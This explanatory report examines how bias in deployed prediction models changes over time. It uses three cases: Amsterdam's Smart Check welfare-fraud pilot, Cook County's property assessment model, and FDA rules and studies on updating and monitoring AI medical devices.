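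Lighthouse describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed when groups differ in the share of people who need investigating, but that is true only of some combinations of measures, and not of the one the city chose. If a model rightly flagged 20% of each group and wrongly flagged another 10%, the groups would match on every measure in the table except the false positive rate.

Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in the Algorithm Register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. If the city had relied only on tests before use, it would have had good reason to adopt the model.

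### What the pilot found

In spring and summer 2023, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged in each round, as measured by the false positive share.

| Round | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First version, old applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
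| Reweighted version, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted version, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Press accounts that the bias moved from migrants and men to Dutch nationals and women therefore match Lighthouse's analysis. But those accounts compare the model's first version on old applications with the corrected version on new ones. The nationality gap had almost disappeared before the pilot, so the change during the pilot was smaller than they suggest. Not every bias reversed, since parents remained more likely to be wrongly flagged.

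Sources agree less about whether the model was useful. Lighthouse found that investigations increased but the chance of finding a problem barely changed. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the city's final evaluation concluded that Smart Check seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse notes that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center, however, describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.

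### Why the pilot differed from the tests

It is fairly clear why the model flagged so many applications. More than half of the cases it had learned from needed investigating, and live applicants were very different. A score of 0.56 might mean a 56% chance that an application needs investigating when half of all applications do. If only 7% do, the same evidence gives a chance of about 9%. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, as Lighthouse points out, but the change in bias is harder to explain.

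A difference between the test and the pilot in how many applicants needed investigating would probably have put people without Dutch nationality at a disadvantage, the reverse of what the pilot found. The error rates in the first table imply that 53% of Dutch nationals in the test did not need investigating, compared with 40% of the others. Suppose the correction gave both groups a false positive share of 16%. Among people who did not need investigating, the model would then wrongly flag 30% of Dutch nationals (16 ÷ 53) and 40% of the others (16 ÷ 40). If these rates stayed the same and 90% of live applicants in both groups did not need investigating, the false positive shares would be 27% and 36%. The pilot's applicants may have differed in other ways, such as their housing or income, that favoured people without Dutch nationality.

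Chance could account for some of the change. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, a relative difference of 22%. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. If the observed rates were instead 20% and 24.4%, the same relative difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in 30. Lighthouse also examined eight demographic characteristics, and making more comparisons increases the likelihood that at least one shows a gap by chance.

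Reweighting alone cannot explain the reversal between men and women, because men were still at a disadvantage after it. It did leave parents worse off. It also left the two nationality groups so close that a small change in applicants or staff decisions could have changed which group was at a disadvantage.

Another possibility is that the people judging the flags used different standards. The pilot showed the same biases by sex and nationality as the caseworkers had. In both cases, staff used real investigations to decide whether a flag was wrong, whereas their checks before the pilot had no consequences. If real investigations found fewer problems among women and Dutch nationals, these groups would have more wrong flags whether a caseworker or a model selected them. This would explain both reversals, but the data are not enough to distinguish it from chance or a change in applicants.

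The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, including its split of the data into training and test sets. The data suggest that the excess flags arose mainly because the applicants were different, and that reweighting contributed to the larger gap for parents. They do not show why the biases by sex and nationality reversed.

### Who decided to stop

Representatives of welfare recipients had opposed Smart Check almost since they first heard of it. The city presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 recipients, advocates and other citizens. In March 2022 the council called for the project to end. It objected to using age as a sign of possible fraud, to the lack of transparency and democratic control, and to processing so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

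The developers removed age and some other inputs in response, but the council had no power to stop the project. The elected city council did not learn of Smart Check until March 2023, shortly before the pilot.

Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, warned that correcting for nationality would not guarantee fairness to subgroups. For example, a model could wrongly flag 15% of both migrants and non-migrants, but 10% of migrant men and 20% of migrant women. In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended ending the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that the project was necessary.

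Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, which was a condition for continuing. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The city council agreed to the alderman's decision on 17 April 2024.

The decision returned the work to caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Gemeente Amsterdam's 2024 letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, said the city would try adding random checks to those staff start on suspicion, to see whether bias affects enforcement. Random checks would also include people whom neither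 a caseworker nor a model would have flagged, a group missing from Smart Check's training data.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that neither technical corrections nor more data can completely remove this kind of bias, because it comes from society and from how officials collect records. Amnesty wants governments to ban risk profiling in social security. Amsterdam's experience supports part of that argument, since the model's labels came from the same subjective decisions it was supposed to improve. But a ban would leave those decisions to caseworkers, whose bias would still have to be measured.

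### Whether the pilot was continuous evaluation

The pilot was a point-in-time evaluation on live applications. The city had promised to monitor the model closely during the pilot, and afterwards if the pilot succeeded, but it reached its verdict from one period of a few months. It judged the pilot on fairness and effectiveness, but its condition on discrimination required a certainty that no sample could provide. A limit set in advance, such as stopping if one sex was wrongly flagged at least 25% more often than the other, would have given the team a standard the model could pass or fail.

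De Koning's extra year could have settled some of the uncertainty. At the pilot's pace, it would have added roughly 4,800 applications. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the gap would then be about 2.4 standard errors, a size chance would produce less than 2% of the time. But the model would also have wrongly flagged more than 500 people. The team could have avoided much of this by scoring applications without acting on the scores and having staff check a random sample.

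The city estimated it had spent €500,000 on the whole project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If its forecast of savings had been right, Smart Check would have paid for itself in about three months. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, recalled discussing with a colleague how else the city could have spent the money, for example on more staff to contact people in person.

Rotterdam took much less care with a similar model, which it used from 2017 to 2021 to score people already receiving welfare. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Lighthouse spent two years seeking the training data, model and code, and in 2023 reported bias against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. By then, Rotterdam had used the scores for years to choose people to investigate, whereas Amsterdam found the problems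 in its own model within months and stopped using it.

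## Bias that changes while the model stays the same: property values in Cook County

Amsterdam could not establish why the bias in its welfare model changed, because the applicants, the model and the way staff judged cases may all have changed between tests. Property taxes are easier to study. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, estimates what each home is worth, normally keeps that estimate for three years, and uses it to tax the owner. House prices change during those years, and each sale shows how far the estimate is from the market price.

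### A tax that fell harder on cheaper homes

An owner's tax bill is proportional to the home's assessed value, so owners pay the same rate only if the county values cheap and expensive homes with equal accuracy. ProPublica's *The Tax Divide*, an investigation with the Chicago Tribune, found that the assessor's office had for years overvalued low-priced properties and undervalued high-priced ones. In 2018, owners of the least expensive homes paid nearly twice the effective tax rate of owners of the most expensive, according to research by Christopher Berry of the University of Chicago, described in Route Fifty's *How One County Fixed Its Broken Property Tax System* (2023).

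Liu, who studied the county's assessments at Washington University in St. Louis, traces much of the problem to the old model. The office fitted a separate linear regression for each township, so an extra bedroom might add the same amount to a home's estimated value anywhere in the township. Using one formula for cheap and expensive areas pulls the estimates towards the middle, making them too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. Staff also changed values by hand without documenting their reasons.

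The assessor lost the March 2018 primary, and the next assessor, Fritz Kaegi, had a new system built, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Value judgment*. It uses gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. A single model covers the whole county and draws on data such as flood risk, airport noise and distance to public transport. The county has 1.1 million residential properties, according to *Bringing Fairness and Transparency in Property Assessments* from the National Association of Counties (NACo).

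The county reassesses a third of its territory each year, so the new system reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022, and the southern and western suburbs (the South) in 2023. Kaegi's office had already reassessed the northern suburbs in 2019 and the South in 2020, but with a separate model for each township.

### How rising prices can remove a bias

Suppose the county assesses a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $500,000 home at $500,000. The cheaper home then rises in price, while the other home's price and both assessments stay the same.

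| | Price of cheaper home | Assessment ÷ price | Price of dearer home | Assessment ÷ price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the county sets the values | $100,000 | 1.20 | $500,000 | 1.00 |
| After the cheaper home gains 20% | $120,000 | 1.00 | $500,000 | 1.00 |
| After the cheaper home reaches $150,000 | $150,000 | 0.80 | $500,000 | 1.00 |

If the tax rate is 2% of assessed value, the owner of the cheaper home pays $2,400 every year. As the home's price rises, that tax falls from 2.4% of the price to 2.0% and then 1.6%, while the other owner pays 2.0% throughout. The bias against the cheaper home's owner disappears and then becomes a bias in that owner's favor. Falling prices have the opposite effect. If the cheaper home's price dropped to $80,000, its ratio of assessed value to price would be 1.50. Liu cites research showing that assessments in Detroit became much more unfair to owners of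 cheap homes because prices fell faster than assessments.

The example also shows why the date of a reassessment matters. Suppose a perfect new model sets both ratios to 1.00. If it is introduced at the start, it removes a bias against the cheaper home. If it is introduced after the 20% gain, it changes nothing. If it is introduced when the home has reached $150,000, it raises the cheaper home's tax bill and leaves the other home's bill unchanged. An evaluator who compared assessments before and after would reach a different conclusion about the same model in each case.

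### What the price slope measures

Liu measures the bias with a price slope, which describes how the ratio of assessment to price changes as homes become more expensive:

ln(assessed value ÷ sale price) = constant + slope × ln(sale price)

In this formula, ln is the natural logarithm. A slope of zero means that cheap and expensive homes have the same ratio on average, and a negative slope means that cheap homes have higher ratios. For the two homes in the example, the slope starts at (ln 1.00 − ln 1.20) ÷ (ln 500,000 − ln 100,000), or about −0.11. It rises to 0 after the cheaper home gains 20% in value, and to about +0.19 when that home reaches $150,000. With a slope of −0.43, a home that sells for twice as much as another has a ratio about 26% lower.

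The slope tends to be negative even when the assessor makes no mistakes. Suppose the county correctly values two identical homes at $200,000 each. One owner sells in a hurry for $180,000, and the other finds an eager buyer at $220,000. The home that sold for less has a ratio of 1.11 and the other has a ratio of 0.91, which gives a slope of −1. Changes in the slope are therefore more informative than its level, and zero is not a realistic target.

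### Chicago in 2021

Liu used 176,567 sales of single-family homes from 2018 to 2022 to compare areas before and after reassessment. Liu estimated how much Chicago's slope changed after the county introduced the new system there, then subtracted the change over the same months in the suburbs that did not yet have it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect all the areas equally. Liu also compared homes sold in the same township and quarter so that a general rise in local prices would not affect the result.

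Chicago's slope was about −0.43 in 2020, and the reassessment raised it by an average of 0.216 over the next two years, roughly halving the bias. A home that sold for twice as much as another now had a ratio about 14% lower, down from a gap of 26%. Relative to a $543,000 home, the assessment of a $200,000 home fell by about 19%, or $39,000. This would save its owner about $660 a year if the whole adjustment came from lowering the cheaper home's assessment. The average error, measured against sale prices, fell from 40% in 2018 to 28% in 2021.

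The improvement lasted through appeals, even though owners of expensive homes appealed more often and won larger reductions. Liu found the same effect of 0.216 in the values after both stages of appeal.

Neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents tend to have cheaper homes, so a bias against cheap homes also affects racial groups differently. Liu found that before the reform, homes in these neighbourhoods had lower assessments than equally priced homes elsewhere, which fits a model that pulled values towards each neighbourhood's average. The reform narrowed this gap, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on price, and similar changes followed reassessments in the suburbs.

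### Why the same system did less in the suburbs

The table shows how the slope changed while assessments stayed fixed and when the county replaced them. The slopes come from a simpler calculation without comparison areas, so they differ slightly from the estimates above.

| Area and period | New values, at the start | Same values, three years later | Replacement values |
|---|---|---|---|
| South, 2017–2020 | −0.46 | −0.38 | −0.36 (township models) |
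| Chicago, 2018–2021 | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| North, 2019–2022 | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| South, 2020–2023 | −0.36 | −0.39 | −0.43 |
| Chicago, 2021–2024 | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| North, 2022–2025 | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.19 |

The northern suburbs had little bias to correct in 2022. Their average error was already about 17%, and the new system reduced it only to 16%.

The South had been as biased as Chicago, but the 2023 reassessment had no detectable effect there (Liu's estimate is 0.007, with a standard error of 0.033). Part of the bias had disappeared before the new system arrived. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Because assessments did not keep up, cheap neighbourhoods became less overvalued. By 2020, before any reassessment, the slope had risen from −0.46 to −0.38.

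A slope of −0.38 is still steep, so rising prices had not solved the whole problem. Liu separates the bias between neighbourhoods from the bias among homes in the same neighbourhood. The slope between neighbourhoods went from −0.23 in 2017 to −0.05 in 2020, and was slightly positive by 2023. Most of the remaining slope was within neighbourhoods, where homes are similar and chance differences in sale prices produce much of it. In Chicago the new system reduced the slope within neighbourhoods from −0.70 to −0.55, but in the South it hardly changed.

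The new system also arrived in the South just as the price trend ended. Sales of the same homes show that prices in the cheapest southern neighbourhoods rose by 24% in 2021 and 19% in 2022, but by only 4% in 2023, when the most expensive neighbourhoods gained 6%. Liu argues that the model set values at the level each neighbourhood had reached, which was too high where prices had been rising fastest. In Chicago, prices kept rising faster in cheap neighbourhoods than in expensive ones after the 2021 reassessment, so the model's values for cheap neighbourhoods were soon relatively low, which reduced the measured bias. Chicago and the South differed in the slope between neighbourhoods, and Liu attributes about half of that difference to bias that was already there and half to the values the model set.

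The 2023 reassessment was still useful because it cut the average error from 36% to about 27%. The error of the old values had grown from about 27% in 2020, probably because prices had risen almost everywhere. Someone who monitored only the price slope would have seen little change over those three years. Liu writes that the reassessment added no accuracy, but Liu is comparing the new values of 2023 with the 2020 values when they were new.

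### How strong the evidence is

The main weakness is that there are only three areas. Liu's preferred statistical test treats each area as one unit. Under this test, the probability of an effect as large as Chicago's arising by chance is 3% when the calculation accounts for neighbourhoods' racial mix and 8% when it does not. Treating the county's 38 townships as separate units brings the probability below 1%, but the county reassesses all the townships in an area together, so they are not independent trials. The probability for the difference between Chicago and the South also depends on the unit used. It is below 1% by township and about 11% by area.

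Other evidence makes chance a less likely explanation for Chicago. The slope changed in the first quarter after the reassessment, and the change held for two years. When the same administration reassessed the northern suburbs in 2019 and the South in 2020 without the new system, the effects were only 0.00 and 0.05.

However, the system differed slightly across the three areas. In 2021, to prevent bias against cheap homes, the office added a step that adjusted values within each township, by price group, towards recent sale prices. It dropped the step before reassessing the suburbs. Chicago's 2024 reassessment also omitted the step but kept about 70% of the earlier improvement, so the step was probably not the main cause, though it may explain part of the difference between Chicago and the suburbs.

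The evidence that the South's overall slope changed between 2017 and 2020 is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. Each slope has a standard error of about 0.06, so the difference of 0.08 would be about one standard error if the slopes were independent. The change between neighbourhoods, from −0.23 to −0.05, is more than two standard errors.

The northern suburbs provide a clearer example of fairness drift, a term that Davis and colleagues introduced in a study of medical models. Between 2022 and 2025, with no general change in assessments, the North's slope worsened from −0.21 to −0.30, a difference of more than two and a half standard errors by the same calculation. The 2025 reassessment then reversed that change. The new system had no detectable effect in the North in 2022 but a clear one (0.105, with a standard error of 0.028) in 2025. This supports Liu's argument that a single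 evaluation can lead people to credit or blame a model for the effects of price changes.

Liu's explanation for the South is partly speculative. The changes in prices and assessments come from records, but the office has not published the production model's raw predictions. To explain why accuracy did not improve, Liu built two models from the office's archived data, one with gradient boosting and one with a simpler regression. They performed similarly from 2019 to 2022. In 2023 the boosted model's error was 26.6%, against 25.9% for the simpler one, which suggests that flexible models may follow a trend too closely when it is about to end. But the difference is small, and it disappeared when the models predicted prices on the day of each sale instead of on 1 January. The northern values of 2022 were also too high where prices had been rising fastest, and Liu does not show that a trend had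 ended there.

Early judgments of the reform depended on when people made them. Route Fifty ran a headline in February 2023 saying the tax system was fixed, before the new system's results for the South were available. Berry's later evaluation found that assessments were "within industry standards" on fairness for the first time in years, according to The Real Deal's *Chicago tax assessor credited with some fixes to unfair system* (2025). The evaluation covered 2019 to 2024 but, as Liu points out, did not estimate what would have happened without the reform.

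### Timing audits by the market

New York requires audits every year, and the EU requires a new conformity assessment when a system changes. Liu proposes instead that someone regularly compare property assessments with sale prices in each part of the market and order a full audit when the results for those parts diverge. Liu acknowledges that nobody has shown this to work better than a fixed schedule.

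Relative prices are a poor substitute for measuring the bias itself, judging by a rough test with the study's own figures. Suppose the rule is to audit whenever prices in the cheapest and most expensive neighbourhoods have moved 10% apart since the last reassessment. In the South this would have triggered an audit after 2021, when prices rose by 24% in the cheapest neighbourhoods and about 9% in the most expensive. But the overall slope hardly changed between 2020 and 2023, and if anything it got worse. In Chicago the gap had reached only about 8% two years after the 2021 reassessment, so the rule would not have triggered an audit by then, although the slope moved from −0.20 to −0.26 by 2024.

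Calculating the slope directly would work better. Auditing whenever the slope moved by 0.08 would have flagged the South by 2020 and the North by 2025, and no other periods. This is not a fair test, because the threshold was chosen after seeing the results. A fair test would set the threshold using earlier years and apply it to later ones. It would also need to count false alarms, since the slope in the South is too imprecise for a change of 0.08 to be reliable evidence of drift.

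The calculation needs assessed values, sale prices and enough sales in each part of the market, and the sales data must be cleaned carefully. Median prices suggested that home values in Chicago's cheapest neighbourhoods did not rise in 2021, but repeat sales of the same homes showed a 16% rise, because the mix of homes sold had changed. Sales between relatives do not reveal market value, and a renovated home that quickly resells can make prices seem to be rising across a neighbourhood. According to slides from the assessors' professional association, IAAO (2024), its standard would exclude about one in ten sales, and the problem is larger in Cook County.

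Once the data are clean, recalculating the slope every quarter takes little work. Follow-up, such as investigating the cause or revaluing hundreds of thousands of homes, takes much more. It therefore makes sense to measure on a fixed schedule and use the trigger only to decide when to follow up.

Almost anyone with the right skills could find and report bias in Cook County's assessments, because the Cook County Assessor's Office publishes its model code, its data and its own evaluations of quality (*How Residential Property Is Valued*). However, outsiders cannot order a general reassessment. Owners can appeal their own assessments, first to the assessor and then to a separate Board of Review, but this is a weak remedy for a bias against cheap homes, because their owners appeal less often.

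The assessor also has political reasons to ignore an alarm. When cheap neighbourhoods have been gaining value, correcting their assessments means raising their taxes. Chicago's 2024 reassessment doubled or tripled some values on the South and West sides, according to Illinois Answers Project's *Brace for impact* (2025), and steep tax rises were likely to follow. More frequent updates would spread out these increases but would also pass on short-lived price changes.

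The assessor is elected, and a new one is about to take office. Pat Hynes defeated Kaegi in the March 2026 primary (Quig, 2026, *Cook County assessor favorite Patrick Hynes vows ‘stability,’ detente with appeals board*) and won the general election in November (WTTW News, 2026, *Pat Hynes on Winning Cook County Assessor Race, Easing Tax Burdens*). A binding rule that set the metric and threshold in advance, and let someone outside the office order the audit, would depend less on who was assessor.

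### Whether this would work in lending or hiring

The method suits the automated home valuations that mortgage lenders use, because later sales show whether the valuations were accurate. Lending decisions are harder to check, because a borrower may take years to repay or default and, as in hiring, nobody finds out how rejected applicants would have done.

A lender could still use outside conditions to decide when to retest a model. Suppose a credit model predicts that 5% of borrowers will default in each of two towns, and then a large factory closes in one of them. If defaults there rise to 10%, the model's scores favour that town's borrowers relative to their risk, and borrowers in the other town pay too much by comparison. A lender that monitored local unemployment could retest the model before most of the defaults happened. Such a warning would have been useful for the credit scores that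 American mortgage lenders had to use. Liu notes that these scores dated from the early 2000s and stayed in force until regulators approved replacements in 2022.

Hiring has no equivalent of a sale price, and Liu's study contains no hiring data. Employers can already calculate impact ratios from their own records, so an outside signal would be more useful for deciding when to recheck whether the model still predicts good work. For example, if a large local employer closed, many capable people would have gaps in their work histories. A supermarket whose model favours long, unbroken work histories could then interview a random sample of low-scoring applicants to see whether it was turning away good workers.

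## Updates approved in advance: medical devices in the United States

Retesting a model helps only if someone can repair it, and a repair is another change that could do harm. In the United States, companies need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell many kinds of medical software, and significant updates normally need it too. Since December 2022, the law has let companies get future updates approved in advance, together with the product.

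### Why the rule on changes discourages repairs

The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). A "device" can be software alone, such as a program that looks for cancer in photographs of skin.

Device makers have three routes to the market. In a 510(k) submission, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If nothing comparable exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence that the device is safe and effective.

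After a device receives 510(k) clearance, its maker needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This protects hospitals from software that FDA has never reviewed. But AI models need repeated adjustment, and each adjustment may need its own application, as Yoo (2025) explains in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*.

Suppose the maker of the skin program learns that it misses more cancers on dark skin than on light skin. Retraining it on more photographs of dark skin would probably help, but the maker would have to apply for clearance of the retrained model, while it could keep selling the old one without applying. The EU's rule on substantial modifications creates a similar incentive to leave a model unchanged.

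### What a change control plan contains

The alternative is a predetermined change control plan, which FDA reviews as part of the original application. The current advice is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which describes three parts:

- A description of the changes the maker intends to make.
- A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change.
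- An assessment of each change's benefits and risks.

If FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release any update that follows it without a new application. If the maker departs from the plan, FDA can generally treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded", and may seize it or seek an injunction.

The August 2025 text replaced the FDA's December 2024 version, which recommended that training and test data represent the people the device is for, including by race, ethnicity, sex, age and severity of disease. The earlier version also recommended that makers consider unintended bias when assessing risks. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the 2025 version still includes unintended bias in the risk assessment. Both versions are recommendations, and a maker can propose a different approach that satisfies the law.

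The FDA advises device makers to list only a few specific changes that they can test. The changes may improve accuracy, add compatible equipment or adapt the device to a particular group of patients. Updates can be automatic and can differ from one hospital to another.

### One update, step by step

FDA's 2024 guidance gives a hypothetical example of an intensive care alarm. A model analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds the alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, does not fall by more than a set margin.

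Suppose the margin is two percentage points and the retrained model gives far fewer false alarms. FDA's example has no figures, so these are invented:

| Patients | Share of emergencies | Detected by original model | Detected by retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 91% | 92% |
| Group B | 20% | 86% | 79% |
| Everyone | 100% | 90.0% | 89.4% |

Overall sensitivity has fallen by only 0.6 points, so the update passes if the test is large enough to rule out a fall of more than two points. But the model now misses 21% of emergencies in group B, up from 14%.

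A plan that applied the same margin to each group would catch this failure. Under the 2024 guidance, a maker that cannot resolve such a failure should record it and not release the update. The maker could then collect more data from group B and try again. FDA asks makers which high-risk groups they need to evaluate, but the guidance sets no maximum gap between groups, so the result depends on what the maker proposes and FDA accepts.

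Testing by group also requires much more data. Estimating a sensitivity of 86% to within two percentage points takes about 1,200 emergencies. If group B accounts for a fifth of emergencies, an ordinary sample would need about 6,000 in total to include 1,200 from group B, though the maker could deliberately collect more cases from that group.

FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original reveals small losses that add up over several updates, like those in the earlier hiring example.

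### Repairs that nobody planned

A plan covers only the problems its maker foresaw. In another of FDA's hypothetical examples, software helps staff take ultrasound images of the shoulder in adults and children. The maker retrains it and wants to advertise better performance in a subset of children, but the plan mentions only accuracy in general, so the maker needs a new application. In a third example, the maker of software for ventilator settings lacked data on one group of patients at first and named that group in its plan. It can therefore release an improvement for that group without reapplying.

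A maker that suspects it has too little data on some group therefore has a good reason to include that group in the plan. A correction for a bias that appears unexpectedly after release still faces the old obstacle.

The plan also permits the listed changes without requiring them, and FDA does not regard it as a deviation if a maker never carries them out. The maker of the skin program could get approval to retrain it on darker skin, find the retraining too expensive, and keep selling the original.

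### What makers must monitor and report

Once a device is on sale, makers must handle complaints, investigate defects and keep records under FDA's quality rules. In its 2024 guidance, FDA also expects makers with a change control plan to monitor safety and effectiveness as they release updates. FDA asks how they will detect changes in performance among groups of patients, how often they will look, and whether they can return a device to an earlier version. But it asks makers with no plan to monitor performance in real use to explain why they don't need one, so such monitoring is not automatic.

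Device makers and hospitals must report harm. A maker generally has 30 days to tell FDA about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, or about a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker.

These reports work best when the failure is obvious, and a gap in error rates usually isn't. Suppose 100 hospitals use the skin program, and in one year it examines 1,000 light-skinned and 200 dark-skinned people with cancer.

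| Patients with cancer | Number | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Dark skin | 200 | 40 | 20% |

At equal error rates, the program would have missed 20 cancers on dark skin instead of 40. The 20 extra misses amount to one per hospital every five years. Each looks like the kind of missed diagnosis that also happens without software, and may be discovered only months later. The program has not malfunctioned, because it is performing as it always has.

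Even complete reporting could mislead. If FDA received reports of all 140 misses, 71% would concern people with light skin, so the program would appear to have a problem with that group. Finding the real gap requires the number of patients with cancer in each group, including those the program diagnosed correctly, which incident reports don't contain.

FDA is aware of part of this problem, and in its 2024 guidance it asks makers how they will track misdiagnoses that do not meet the criteria for an adverse event. ECRI (2026), a patient-safety nonprofit, expanded its reporting network in August to cover AI errors and called for more data on them. More reports would help to identify dangerous failures, but they would still not measure the difference between groups.

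Sudden changes are easier to notice than gradual ones. In the early months of Covid-19, alerts from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, rose by 43%, and staff temporarily switched it off. A model that slowly got worse for a tenth of its patients would not cause a similar jump in alerts.

### What FDA has asked about performance in real use

In September 2025, FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices after release. The request followed an FDA advisory committee meeting in November 2024. FDA was interested in "identifying and managing performance drift", including changes in a device's inputs and outputs (quoted in Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). It asked about metrics, data sources, and what should trigger action, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

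On 18 August 2026 FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, in which it again asked about monitoring after release. The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. FDA proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Business supports that approach in principle, judging by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), though the Chamber wants it refined. AI is also among FDA's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor's (2026) *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

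Discussion papers and requests for comments create no duties for makers. On 3 December, ECRI (2026) announced a more practical step, an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. This monitoring can reveal bias only if participating hospitals record results by patient group.

### Whether keeping a model accurate keeps it fair

Monitoring could also mean tracking overall accuracy and updating the model whenever accuracy falls. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tested how this affects the gaps between groups, using records of 1,739,666 operations performed between 2013 and 2023 on about a million patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

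The researchers trained three models on the 2013 records to predict death, unplanned readmission to hospital, and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models resembled a risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons that helps doctors and patients decide about operations. Race was not an input. The researchers then tested the models on data from every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black patients with White patients and women with men.

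They left one copy of each model unchanged and updated another whenever its calibration got significantly worse. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk have the predicted outcome. The monitoring system measured calibration across all patients together, which Davis and colleagues describe as current practice. Over the ten years, it triggered two updates of the mortality model, six of the readmission model and four of the pneumonia model.

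| Model and measure | Groups | Gap without updates | Gap with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy | Women and men | Widened | Returned to near its starting level |
| Mortality, accuracy | Women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy | Women and men | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Pneumonia, accuracy | Black and White | Widened | Still widened, though accuracy improved for both |
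| Readmission, accuracy | Black and White | Stable | Stable |
| Pneumonia, calibration | Women and men | Narrowed | Stable, and wider in later years than without updates |

Keeping a model accurate overall therefore did not reliably keep it fair. Updating helped with some gaps, had no detectable effect on others, and left one wider than it would have been without updates.

Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration became more equal between men and women because its predictions for men got worse. Updating improved the predictions for both sexes, but more for men, so the gap remained. A regulator who looked only at the gap would have preferred the model without updates, even though its predictions were worse.

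Whether the models performed better for women or for men also depended on the metric from the start. In 2013 the models were between 9 and 13 percentage points more accurate for women. Yet the share of later readmissions that the readmission model detected was 14 points lower for women than for men, and the share of pneumonia cases that the pneumonia model detected was 18 points lower. Women had fewer complications and the models gave fewer false alarms about them, which raised accuracy even though the models missed a larger share of the women who needed attention. As the accuracy gap widened, men therefore fell further behind on that measure.

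For patients as a whole, the updates restored the readmission model's accuracy but reduced its sensitivity to below the 2013 level. Readmissions had fallen from 9.3% of operations to 7.3%, so the updates probably lowered the predicted risks, and fewer patients crossed the fixed threshold for high risk.

### How an update can move an error from one group to another

The updates in the study were recalibrations, which adjust a model's predictions without retraining it. A linear recalibration, for example, uses this formula:

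new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The log-odds are another way of writing the risk, ln(risk ÷ (1 − risk)), and a and b are estimated from recent patients' data. The same formula corrects every patient's prediction, so if most recent patients belong to one group, that group largely determines the correction for everyone.

Men had 91% of the operations in the study. Suppose a model predicts a 2% risk of pneumonia for every patient, which is right for women, but the true risk for men has risen to 3%. The average risk is now 2.91% (0.91 × 3% + 0.09 × 2%), so recalibration raises every prediction to 2.91%.

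| | True risk | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3% | 1.00 point too low | 0.09 points too low |
| Women | 2% | None | 0.91 points too high |
| Average size of error | | 0.91 points | 0.16 points |

The update makes the model much more accurate overall, but its predictions for women, which were right before, are now almost 50% too high. Separate corrections for men and women would avoid this, if there were enough recent data on women and the maker were willing to treat the sexes differently.

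Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They made many comparisons without a formal correction, although they used a stricter statistical threshold than usual. They could compare only two racial groups because the others were too small. The models were built for research and did not guide treatment. Full retraining might also have affected the gaps differently. These limits make it unsafe to predict from this study which gaps an update will widen in another hospital. They matter less for the conclusion that someone has to check each group after an update, because the study found several gaps that an overall check would have missed.

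Changes in patients and medical practice probably caused much of this drift, as changes in house prices did in Cook County. In medicine the outcome is often known within weeks, so evaluators can soon calculate error rates for each group.

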